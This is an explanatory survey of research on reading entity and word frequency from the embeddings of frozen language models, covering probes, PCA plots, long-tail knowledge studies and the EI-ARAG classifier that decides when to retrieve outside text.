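# Reading entity frequency from the embeddings of frozen language models

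## Frozen models, layers, probes and entity frequency

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its training text can run to trillions of words, and names occur in it very unevenly. Some film directors appear in hundreds of thousands of documents, others in two or three. The trained model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers with which it represents words, retain some information about how often names occurred. Researchers extract this information partly to understand what a model retains from training, and partly because it could be useful in practice. If the vectors show that a name was rare in training, a system built around the model could look the answer up instead of letting the model guess.

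In this literature an entity is a named person, place, work or organisation, and entity frequency is the number of times the training text mentions it.

### One question, layer by layer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a question such as "Who was the director of Rashomon?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens. Common words usually get their own token, but the tokenizer splits unusual names into pieces. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

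The model then looks up each token's vector in a table with one row per token. This vector is the input embedding, or layer 0, and it doesn't depend on the neighbouring tokens. If the tokenizer splits the film's title into "Rash" and "omon", the piece "Rash" gets the same vector it would have in an article about skin conditions. At this layer, the model has not yet combined the two pieces into a representation of the film.

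A stack of transformer blocks then changes the vectors step by step (the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has 48). At each token position, block number l does the following:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that position after layer l. Layer l computes it by adding two terms to the previous vector. The attention term, a(l), is a weighted average over transformed vectors from the current position and all earlier ones, with weights that depend on the text. The other term, m(l), is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that operates on the current position alone.

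Layer 1, the output of the first block, is therefore the first layer where the vector for "omon" can contain information about "Rash". Since attention only runs backwards, the final token of the title (the last name token) is the earliest position at which the model has processed the whole name. The wording of the prompt also affects what the hidden state at that position can contain. In this question, it can contain information from "Who was the director of" as well as the title, while in "Rashomon was directed by" it can contain information only from the title.

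After the last layer, L, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p = softmax(W h(L)). If the model answers correctly, the top token begins the name "Akira Kurosawa". Geva and colleagues traced how models recall such facts, using about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" for each of two models. The early MLPs add attributes of the entity to the hidden state at the last token of its name, information from the words that express the relation moves to the final position, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute. When they blocked attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. They chose only prompts that the models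 already answered correctly, so the results provide little evidence about how recall fails.

Many studies want one vector per question, not one per token. The usual device is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all N tokens:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, pool vectors from Meta's LLaMA 2 in this way before a classifier determines whether to look an answer up. At layer 0, pooling discards word order. Director questions built from one template share every word except the title, so their pooled vectors at layer 0 can differ only because of the tokens in the titles and how many there are. From layer 1 on, the average also includes whatever attention has mixed in.

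### Reading a frozen model with a probe

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights don't change during the study. Researchers run text through it, save the hidden states and train a much smaller model on them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did this with image-recognition networks and called the small classifiers probes. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure.

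Belinkov (2021) gives the general definition of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. The original model f turns an input x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g learns from labelled pairs (x, z) to map that representation to some property z, while f only supplies the vectors.

For a yes-or-no property the standard probe is a logistic regression. Let y = 1 if a film's entity frequency lies above some cut-off and y = 0 if it does not. The probe computes

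p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

where N is now the number of training examples. The sum punishes confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this same form to test whether models separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe works if frequent films lie further along it than rare ones. To predict a count instead of a category, a researcher fits a linear regression, typically on the logarithm of the count.

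A good score means that a probe can predict the property from the hidden states. Belinkov stresses that this does not show that the model uses the property.

A poor score is also easy to misread, because a probe can fail even when the vectors contain the information. Alain and Bengio point out that information in the strict sense cannot grow with depth, because each layer depends only on the one before it. Yet in ResNet-50, an image network, the error of their probes fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block, because the information had become easier for a linear classifier to read. Similarly, the layer 0 vectors already identify every token of "Rashomon", so anyone with a table of counts could look up the film's frequency. A linear probe has no such table, so it succeeds only where frequency is already close to a linear function of the model's vectors.

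### Entity frequency as a sign of knowledge

A language model should recall facts about frequent entities better, because each mention gives training another chance to adjust the weights towards the facts in the surrounding text. For example, directors' names tend to appear near the titles of their films. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of signal and noise. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their vectors overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a concept's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. The paper uses this explanation to motivate its statistics but does not derive them from it.

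Counting mentions is hard because a program has to decide whether "Dante" in a given document means the poet, and because many companies keep their training text private. Researchers therefore often use a measure of popularity, such as Wikipedia page views, as a substitute. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for one fully open training corpus, page views track real counts well overall but become unreliable for obscure entities.

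Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran entity-linking software over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each question in two trivia collections, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 matching documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. The counts are noisy. In a hand check of 300 documents, a third had enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent had something relevant.

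Questions about rare things are probably not harder in themselves, since human annotators who had the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues tested this more directly by training a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus, then training another after deleting every relevant document for 100 questions from each frequency band, about 30 percent of the corpus in total. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on questions that had few, since both models failed most of those.

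They also tried a cruder measure, close to entity frequency itself, that counts the documents mentioning the question entity, whether or not the other entity appears. This count tracked accuracy across the whole collection, but not among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents. This suggests that entity frequency predicts knowledge largely because famous entities are mentioned alongside more other entities. It should therefore predict worst for obscure facts about well-known things, such as the rarely named composer of a famous film.

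*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) looks only at the entity in the question, because that is available before anyone knows the answer. The paper introduces PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts, with one fixed template for each of 16 types of relation, such as "Who was the director of [film]?" It measures an entity's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular entities. The strongest of the ten models tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly but 19 percent of the 4,000 least popular ones. GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 16 percent of those 4,000 correctly.

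Accuracy rose with page views for questions about directors but not for questions about countries, where a model can often guess the answer from how a name looks.

Mallen and colleagues then used the pattern to decide when to use retrieval, which fetches outside text to add to the prompt. Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17 percent of the questions but made its correct answers wrong on another 10 percent, mostly where the fetched paragraph did not contain the answer. Their rule retrieves only when the entity's page views fall below a threshold, which they tuned separately for each relation on held-out questions. The best version reached 46.5 percent accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. Smaller models gained little because their own answers were rarely better than those with retrieval, so the rule used retrieval for nearly every question.

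### Newer models and the long tail

GPT-3 and BLOOM are old models, and the gap between popular and rare entities has changed since. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent measurement, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject.

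Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts and 63.3 percent of the encoded rare ones. Roughly 84 percent of all the popular facts and 60 percent of all the rare ones were therefore both encoded and directly recallable. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Rarity still lowers this model's performance considerably, mostly by making encoded facts harder to recall. The percentages depend on a strict definition, applied equally to popular and rare facts, in which one failed question out of four disqualifies a fact.

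Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, report much worse results. They tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, and found that 67 to 93 percent were unknown, depending on model and language. Even in the most popular tenth, at least 58 percent were unknown for each model. Popularity barely separated known facts from unknown ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random known fact above a random unknown one, was at most 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing.

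Aijaz and colleagues found that none of eight sampled answers was right in 91 to 98 percent of cases, and concluded that the unknown facts are missing from the models. That does not quite follow, because they never showed the models the surrounding passage, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that doing so can elicit facts that direct questions do not. The two studies also used different models and material. Testing a frontier model on the same Arabic facts would help settle how many are absent and how many are just hard to retrieve.

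Two other results from 2026 show how much depends on what counts as rare. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, a topic with 32 catalogued works. Over all 24 topics, however, its scores were almost uncorrelated with topic frequency, which Smith and colleagues attribute to most of the scores being close to the maximum. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, drew questions from web pages that standard quality filters discard, choosing facts on which sources disagree. The three strongest models failed to produce a single correct, error-free account on fewer than 3 percent of the questions, while a model with 2 billion parameters failed on 81 percent. But one of the sample questions is about Mother Teresa's date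 of birth, so although the source page may be obscure, the entity is well known.

### Four quantities that come apart

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one measurement in place of another. Suppose three web pages mention a potter called Rose Baker. Her entity frequency is three, but the words in her name are frequent because "rose" and "baker" are ordinary English words. A program that only matches strings will overcount her, because it also counts every other Rose Baker on the web.

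For country names, word frequency and entity frequency mostly go together, so Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, could use a word-frequency score as a stand-in for entity frequency. They studied when models give a memorised capital city even though the prompt states a false one. Most of their 31 models kept to the memorised capital more often for frequent countries. This effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models may have seen so much text that they reliably remember the capitals of even rare countries, or the word-frequency score may no longer match their training data. Fouilhé and colleagues leave both explanations open, and a word-frequency score cannot be used to tell which is right.

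How much a model has learned about Baker is a separate question from how often her name appeared in its training data. Three short biographies could teach it more than three hundred exhibition lists that print only her name. Models can even treat invented names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two commercial models claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14 to 20 percent of such names.

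Whether a model knows about an entity also doesn't determine whether a given answer is true. A model that has stored nothing about Baker may correctly guess that she was born in London, while one that has stored her birthplace may fail to produce it, as Gemini-3-Pro did with many rare facts. Fame can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they tend to pick well-known wrong options over little-known right ones. If a question asks whether Baker learned her craft from a neighbour or from Picasso, a model may well choose Picasso even if the neighbour is the right answer.

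## Word frequency in embeddings: plots and correlations

Word frequency is the easiest of these quantities to count. Most of the evidence that embeddings encode it dates from 2018 to 2024 and covers models that are small and old by current standards. A few studies from 2026 cover somewhat newer models.

Word counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a hundred times as often as the thousandth. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm of frequency, which turns every tenfold difference into a step of the same size.

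### Rare and popular words in different regions

Gong, He and colleagues (2018), in *FRAGE*, examined two sets of word vectors. One was trained on Google News using word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The other came from a transformer trained on English-German translation. They called the most frequent 20 percent of each vocabulary popular and the rest rare. In a two-dimensional projection, popular and rare words lay in different regions. In the word2vec space, the nearest neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away.

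In both sets, more than 90 percent of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare. But 80 percent of the vocabulary is defined as rare, so that share would be expected by chance. The projections are better evidence, as is the fact that the neighbours of rare words were usually unrelated to them in meaning.

Gong and colleagues suggest that this happens because all the vectors start near the origin and training moves a word's vector mostly when that word appears. On average, the vectors of common words moved twice as far as those of rare words, which stayed close to where they began. A vector's position therefore partly reflects how much training it received.

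They regarded this as a defect because more than half of the rare words were nouns, such as company and city names, which should lie near popular words with similar meanings. To remove the frequency information, they trained a second network to tell popular words from rare ones by their vectors, while training the main model both to do its task and to make the second network fail. The resulting vectors improved performance in word similarity, language modelling, translation and text classification. Much of the frequency information in the original vectors was therefore probably a by-product of training and unnecessary for these tasks.

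### Why a language model has to learn base rates

Predicting the next token gives a model a more direct reason to encode frequency. Suppose a model had to guess the next token without seeing any context. If token i makes up a share f_i of the text and the model gives it probability p_i, the average loss is

−Σ f_i log p_i

which is lowest when p_i = f_i for every token. The best guess is the base rate. Context allows much better predictions, but their average over the whole text should still come out close to the base rates. If "the" makes up 5 percent of all tokens, a well-trained model should give it an average probability of about 5 percent.

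The output matrix W is a natural place to store this. Its row for token i is the output embedding w_i. Each training example shifts w_i in proportion to

(y_i − p_i) h(L)

where y_i is 1 if token i really comes next and 0 otherwise. Training thus pulls w_i towards the hidden state whenever token i is the right answer and pushes it slightly away on every other occasion. A token that never occurs receives only pushes. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes earlier work that blames these pushes for a drift of rare and unused tokens in one common direction. Subtracting the average vector from all the others nearly removed the resulting lopsidedness. In models such as GPT-2, which use one table for both input and output, the drift also affects layer 0.

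Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, work out what form the encoding should take. Let α_i be the probability that the model gives token i, averaged over many contexts. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and averaging gives approximately

log α_i ≈ w_i · μ − B

where μ is the average final hidden state and B is a constant shared by all tokens. The logarithm of a token's average probability should therefore be close to a linear function of its output embedding, and the relevant direction is simply the average hidden state. The derivation swaps the logarithm of an average for the average of a logarithm, which works well only if a token's score varies little between contexts. It should work worse for a piece like "omon", which is very improbable almost everywhere and quite probable after "Rash".

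Cho and colleagues ran 8,192 Wikipedia passages through four models, averaged each model's predictions and regressed the log probabilities on its output embeddings. The regressions explained 86 to 89 percent of the variance, while regressions on random numbers explained almost none. Input embeddings also carry this information, but less reliably. In Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J, the two models with separate input tables, regressions on the input embeddings explained 81 and 66 percent of the variance.

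They also edited output embeddings along this direction, trying to make chosen tokens up to 20 times more or less probable. The result typically missed the target by about 20 percent in the smallest GPT-2, but by a factor of almost two in GPT-2 XL. Because the output embedding feeds straight into the softmax, such edits are almost certain to change token probabilities somewhat, so this result is not evidence that earlier layers use frequency.

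These regressions used the model's own average predictions, which only approximate frequencies in the training text. For Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved checkpoints, Cho and colleagues could use real counts from a sample of 14.3 billion training tokens. The output embeddings encoded log frequency very early in training, before most of the weights had moved noticeably towards their final values, so base rates are apparently among the first things a language model learns. Larger models ended up with a slightly better fit but did not start encoding frequency any sooner.

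### A frequency direction in 20 models

The LessWrong post *LLMs appear to universally learn a feature in their embeddings* extends the search to 20 models with between 10 million and 70 billion parameters. It first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular axes and orders them by how much the vectors vary along each. It then regresses log token frequency on each axis and combines the axes with a significant relationship into one direction. Positions along this direction typically correlate at about 0.9 with log frequency in both input and output embeddings. This corresponds to about 81 percent of the variance, in line with Cho and colleagues.

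The training text of most of these models is private, so the author counted tokens in OpenWebText, an open collection of English web pages. The correlations were weakest for CodeGemma, a family of models for writing code, probably because their training text looks least like ordinary web pages. As a check, the author trained two small models on Shakespeare, where exact counts are available, and one of these gave the highest correlation of all. But their tokens are single characters, so each model has only a few dozen, and the embeddings probably have hundreds of dimensions. A regression can fit so few points closely whatever the vectors contain, so the Pythia result is the better check.

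One reader of the post objected that the models may not learn the direction, since rare tokens could just stay near their random starting values. The author agreed that tokens seen once or twice are badly trained and become outliers. Whether the direction is learned hardly matters for reading frequency from the vectors. It matters more for claims about what the model does with the information, and the post has little evidence for those. Adding the direction to GPT-2's final hidden state could change the answer " Paris" to the rarer " Cologne" or the more common " London", but only at very large multiples.

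*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) works backwards from the same relationship in newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It estimates token frequencies p̂ from open text and calculates the hidden state that would make the model predict exactly those frequencies:

ĥ = log(p̂) W⁺

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. This vector represents an "average token". Certain directions at the edge of the matrix's spectrum favour frequent tokens, and filtering them out improved the models' vectors for whole texts. As in the work of Gong and colleagues eight years earlier, vectors became better representations of meaning once they contained less about frequency.

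### Frequency after the first layer

From layer 1 on, the same word has a different vector in every sentence, and the geometry becomes harder to describe. Vectors from BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words, mostly lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated words look similar. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the space and concludes that the vectors are in fact isotropic (evenly spread over all directions) when viewed in the right way. Huang and colleagues cite this paper as the model for colouring their LLaMA 2 plots by log entity frequency.

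*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) repeated the test by grouping the vectors into clusters and centring each cluster. BERT and its variant RoBERTa became almost isotropic but GPT-2 did not, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests the results differ because the earlier work measured isotropy by cosine similarity. Whichever measure is right, clusters are evidence about frequency only if common and rare words fall into different ones.

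Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, measured frequency directly. They took BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus at each layer. A token with hidden state h then gets the surprisal score

G = −log p(h | μ_l, Σ_l)

where μ_l and Σ_l are the mean and covariance at layer l. Apart from constants, G is half the squared distance of h from the mean, after rescaling each direction by how much the vectors vary along it. The score measures how unusual a vector is for its layer.

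Li and colleagues correlated the score with log frequency on another 5,000 sentences. The correlation was strong in the lower layers, where common tokens lay near the centre and rare ones at the edge. It weakened steadily in higher layers and disappeared in XLNet's last layers, while a small correlation remained in the other two models. But in PCA plots of RoBERTa's vectors at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, rare tokens occupied a separate region at every layer, and the separation did not visibly weaken. Li and colleagues could not explain why the correlation falls.

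The two results may be compatible. G adds up deviations along 768 directions, so if frequency still shifted the vectors along only one or two of them, G would barely change, but a plot or a linear probe could detect the shift.

Results for single dimensions are consistent with this. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied BERT's dimensions 308 and 381, whose weights are unusually large in every layer. The size of the hidden state along both dimensions correlates with token frequency far more than it does along random ones. The correlation for dimension 308 is strong in the first layers and weak in the last, but for dimension 381 it peaks in the middle layers. A plot of frequency information by layer can therefore look quite different depending on what a researcher measures.

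BERT also depends on these dimensions. Disabling both cut its accuracy on a sentence-inference test from 84.5 to 58.4 percent, while disabling two random dimensions made no difference. Disabling the original two also made BERT fill gaps with common words more often and rare words less often. However, these dimensions also help direct attention to punctuation and special markers, so the loss of frequency information may not explain the drop in accuracy.

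Frequency also affects how much a word's vectors vary. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained a probe to identify words from their BERT vectors and measured the smallest sphere that contains all of a word's vectors. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), rare words are easier to identify and their vectors are less diverse. The vectors of common words spread out more because those words appear in more kinds of sentence.

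A token's frequency depends only on which token it is, which is one reason to expect frequency to be readable in early layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token from the hidden states at each layer. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, where the input token's representation is harder to separate from everything else.

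### Early guesses at the next token

So far frequency has meant how common the input token is. A model's early layers also favour common tokens as predictions. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, passages from Wikipedia cut off at random points. At each layer they used a tuned lens, a small trained map that converts a hidden state into next-token predictions:

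h(l) → A_l h(l) + b_l → final normalisation → W

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l are trained so that the predictions match those of the last layer as closely as possible. Gupta and colleagues then sorted the top prediction into one of four buckets: the 10 most frequent tokens, the next 90, the next 900, and the rest. The first bucket accounts for about a quarter of Wikipedia's tokens and the last for 35 to 40 percent.

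At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions came from the 10 most frequent tokens, compared with 33 percent at the final layer. About 80 percent of those early predictions changed by the final layer, as did almost all of the few that came from the rarest bucket of tokens. At layer 1 the model has combined little of the context, so it predicts almost as if it had none, and without context common tokens are the most likely to be right.

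The early guesses could partly be a property of the lens, because its trained offset b_l can supply the base rates by itself if the hidden state contains little useful information. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens and concluded that the pattern reflects information in the layers. Even so, a preference for predicting "the" is not evidence that the model records how common the input word "Rashomon" is.

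### How to read a two-dimensional plot

Many claims about frequency are based on plots that reduce hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two. A PCA plot shows each vector's position on the two axes along which the vectors vary most and omits the other axes, however informative they are.

This example uses eight invented works, each with a three-dimensional vector. The first coordinate is 10 for films and −10 for novels, the second is 5 for English titles and −5 for Japanese ones, and the third is 1 for works frequent in the training text and −1 for rare ones.

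| Kind of work | Vector if frequent | Vector if rare | Position in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English film | (10, 5, 1) | (10, 5, −1) | (10, 5) |
| Japanese film | (10, −5, 1) | (10, −5, −1) | (10, −5) |
| English novel | (−10, 5, 1) | (−10, 5, −1) | (−10, 5) |
| Japanese novel | (−10, −5, 1) | (−10, −5, −1) | (−10, −5) |

The variances along the three axes are 100, 25 and 1. PCA keeps the first two axes, which hold 125/126, or 99.2 percent, of the total variance. The resulting plot shows four dots, each a frequent work lying exactly on top of a rare one. Colouring the dots by frequency would suggest that the vectors contain no information about frequency.

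A logistic probe with weights w = (0, 0, 5) and b = 0 gives every frequent work a probability of σ(5) = 0.993 and every rare one σ(−5) = 0.007, so it classifies all eight correctly. Training finds these weights because it uses the labels to fit the direction that separates them, whereas PCA doesn't use the labels.

If the third coordinate were 20 and −20, frequency would become the first axis and dominate the plot. This is roughly what happens in GPT-2's output embeddings, where Cho and colleagues found that the directions most closely related to token probability are among the top principal components. So a clear separation in a PCA plot is good evidence that a linear probe would succeed, but a mixed plot is very weak evidence that it would fail. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a probe can separate almost any labelling of its training examples, so only its score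 on new examples counts.

Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear. t-SNE converts the distances from each point to the others into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page so that the neighbour probabilities there are as similar as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph and lays the graph out in two dimensions. Both usually keep close neighbours together. In the example above, the twins are 2 units apart and the next nearest work is 10 units away, so each frequent work would probably land beside its rare twin, and the colours would again look mixed.

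Larger distances in these plots, such as the gaps between clusters, are unreliable because both methods adjust for local density. A tight group and a scattered one can therefore come out the same size. With small neighbourhood settings, both methods can also break a smooth gradient, such as one from rare to common tokens, into separate clusters. The axes have no fixed meaning, so no direction in the plot represents frequency. Li and colleagues found common tokens near the centre and rare ones around the edge, which is the kind of difference in density that these methods tend to even out.

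### From words to entities

At layer 0, a frequency direction can only measure how common the tokens in a name are, so it would rank the film *Her* far above *Rashomon*, regardless of which film the training text mentions more. Some systems instead give each entity its own vector. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, probed eight kinds of entity vector for popularity, defined as the number of links to the entity's page from other Wikipedia pages.

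The experiments had three tasks. In the first, a linear regression predicted the logarithm of an entity's link count. In the second, a logistic regression sorted entities into four bins: 1 to 10 links, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. In the third, a logistic regression predicted which of two entities had more links, either for unrestricted pairs or for pairs whose link counts differed by a factor of two, five or ten. The training sets were deliberately small, with 500 entities per label. The table gives the linear regression's error (lower is better) and F1 scores out of 100 for the other two tasks (higher is better).

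| Entity vectors | Regression error | Four bins | Any pair | Tenfold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average or guessing) | 1.15 | about 25 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Wikipedia2Vec (text and links) | 0.84 | 62.6 | 66.5 | 87.3 |
| Ganea and Hofmann (words around mentions) | 1.03 | 60.3 | 68.1 | 95.0 |
| RNN (learned while matching names to entities) | 1.04 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 95.6 |
| BERT-large (page text) | 0.97 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 92.7 |
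| Averaged word2vec (page text) | 1.05 | 46.9 | 56.2 | 72.9 |
| BigGraph (knowledge graph only) | 1.21 | 43.4 | 56.9 | 78.8 |

The vectors contain coarse information about popularity but no precise count. The best regression, on Wikipedia2Vec, explained only about 47 percent of the variance, compared with about 29 percent for BERT-large. Wikipedia2Vec is trained to predict links between entities, and learning how often each entity is linked directly helps with that task. Most errors in the binned task involved entities that had 10 to 100 links or were close to the edge of a bin. Very obscure and very famous entities were easiest to place.

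BERT's result is not clear evidence that it remembers entity frequency from its training text. Runge and Hovy made its entity vectors by averaging the last layer over the first 512 words of each Wikipedia page, and the wording of a page can reveal how famous its subject is. Averaged word2vec vectors of the same text, which ignore word order, reached 72.9 on pairs with a tenfold difference. BERT-large scored 20 points higher, which could come from what it learned about the entity in training or from extracting more information from the page.

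The RNN vectors show most clearly that embeddings can encode an entity's frequency without encoding much factual knowledge about it. A probe detected tenfold differences in popularity better from these vectors than from any others, yet it scored 6 out of 100 when assigning entities to 20 broad types, such as person or place, where guessing gives about 5. Its predictions of the century in which a person was born were also close to guessing.

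Popularity can also be mistaken for factual knowledge. Runge and Hovy used probes to predict which of two places had the larger area or population, and BERT-large scored between 71 and 79. But in 60 to 70 percent of the pairs, the larger place also had more links, so a probe could do fairly well by choosing the more famous one.

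## A classifier on first-layer embeddings that decides when to look things up

Huang and colleagues built a retrieval system on the idea that a model's embeddings reflect how often an entity appeared in its training data. Their method, EI-ARAG (embedding-informed adaptive retrieval-augmented generation), uses a question's vectors from layer 1 of a frozen model to predict whether outside text would help the model answer.

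A rule that makes this yes-or-no choice is called a gate. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid the drawbacks of two kinds that already existed in 2024. The popularity threshold of Mallen and colleagues works only for questions about one identifiable entity whose popularity is known. The other kind, used in *RetrievalQA* (2024), asks the model whether it needs to retrieve, and retrieves if the answer is yes. This takes an extra run of the model, and language models tend to overestimate what they know.

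### From question to decision

For "Who was the director of Rashomon?", EI-ARAG works in five steps:

1. The tokenizer cuts the question into N tokens.
2. The model computes one hidden state per token, up to layer 1.
3. Mean pooling averages the N hidden states into a single vector h̄.
4. A small neural network C with three layers turns this vector into a decision, y = C(h̄).
5. If y = 1, a search engine fetches passages and the system adds them to the prompt. If y = 0, the model answers from memory.

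The paper is ambiguous about step 2 because one sentence uses "1st layer" to mean the input embeddings. But its appendix specifies the first contextualised layer, which is layer 1 in the numbering used here.

To get training labels, Huang and colleagues run the model on each training question with and without retrieved passages. The label is 1 if the result with retrieval is better. Two of their examples show that retrieval can help or hurt. Asked for the mother of the journalist Melissa Benn, LLaMA 2 wrongly answers "Hilary Mantel" from memory, but with a passage about Benn it correctly answers Caroline Benn. Asked for the occupation of Peter W. Barca, it correctly answers "politician" from memory, but it answers "actor" when the search engine retrieves a passage about a play based on a work by Calderón de la Barca. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025), which proposes a different gate, describes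 such near misses as a particular problem with PopQA, the collection of templated questions that Mallen and colleagues introduced.

Huang and colleagues trained the network on three quarters of PopQA and tested it on the remaining quarter, about 3,500 questions. They trained it for up to 50 rounds and kept the version that did best on validation data.

### Accuracy and number of retrievals

The table gives the PopQA results for LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last column is not from the paper. It shows the accuracy to expect from a gate that retrieves equally often but picks the questions at random. For a gate that retrieves on a share r of the questions, this is

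24.64 + r × (29.55 − 24.64)

| Gate | Accuracy (%) | Questions with retrieval (%) | Random gate, same share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 24.64 | 0 | 24.64 |
| Always retrieve | 29.55 | 100 | 29.55 |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 27.78 | 88.98 | 29.01 |
| Yes-or-no prompt with information about time | 29.21 | 95.15 | 29.31 |
| Popularity threshold | 31.99 | 69.80 | 28.07 |
| EI-ARAG | 33.08 | 57.89 | 27.48 |
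| Oracle | 37.62 | 75.36 | 28.34 |

The oracle is a hypothetical gate that always makes the right choice. EI-ARAG comes closest to it, and retrieves less often than any other gate in the table that retrieves at all. It beats a random gate by 5.6 points, which is far too much to be luck. The two prompts do no better than a random gate, so asking LLaMA 2 whether it needed retrieval did not help here.

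EI-ARAG's advantage over the popularity threshold is less certain, at 1.09 points, or about 38 questions. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and Huang and colleagues report only one figure per method. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't include one. EI-ARAG also beat the threshold on two GPT-Neo models, by 1.15 points with 1.3 billion parameters and by 1.24 with 2.7 billion. Those models can answer so few questions without retrieval that it nearly always helps, and EI-ARAG retrieved on 84 and 94 percent of the questions.

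TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, is a harder test because many of its questions involve several entities, so the popularity threshold does not apply. Huang and colleagues sampled 2,700 questions for training and 900 for testing, and took passages from Google Search. LLaMA 2 answered 47.33 percent correctly without retrieval and 62.33 percent with retrieval on every question. EI-ARAG hardly differed from always retrieving. It answered 62.67 percent correctly, three more questions out of 900, and retrieved on 92.11 percent of them, which saved 71 searches. The oracle reached 68.56 percent while retrieving on 52.67 percent.

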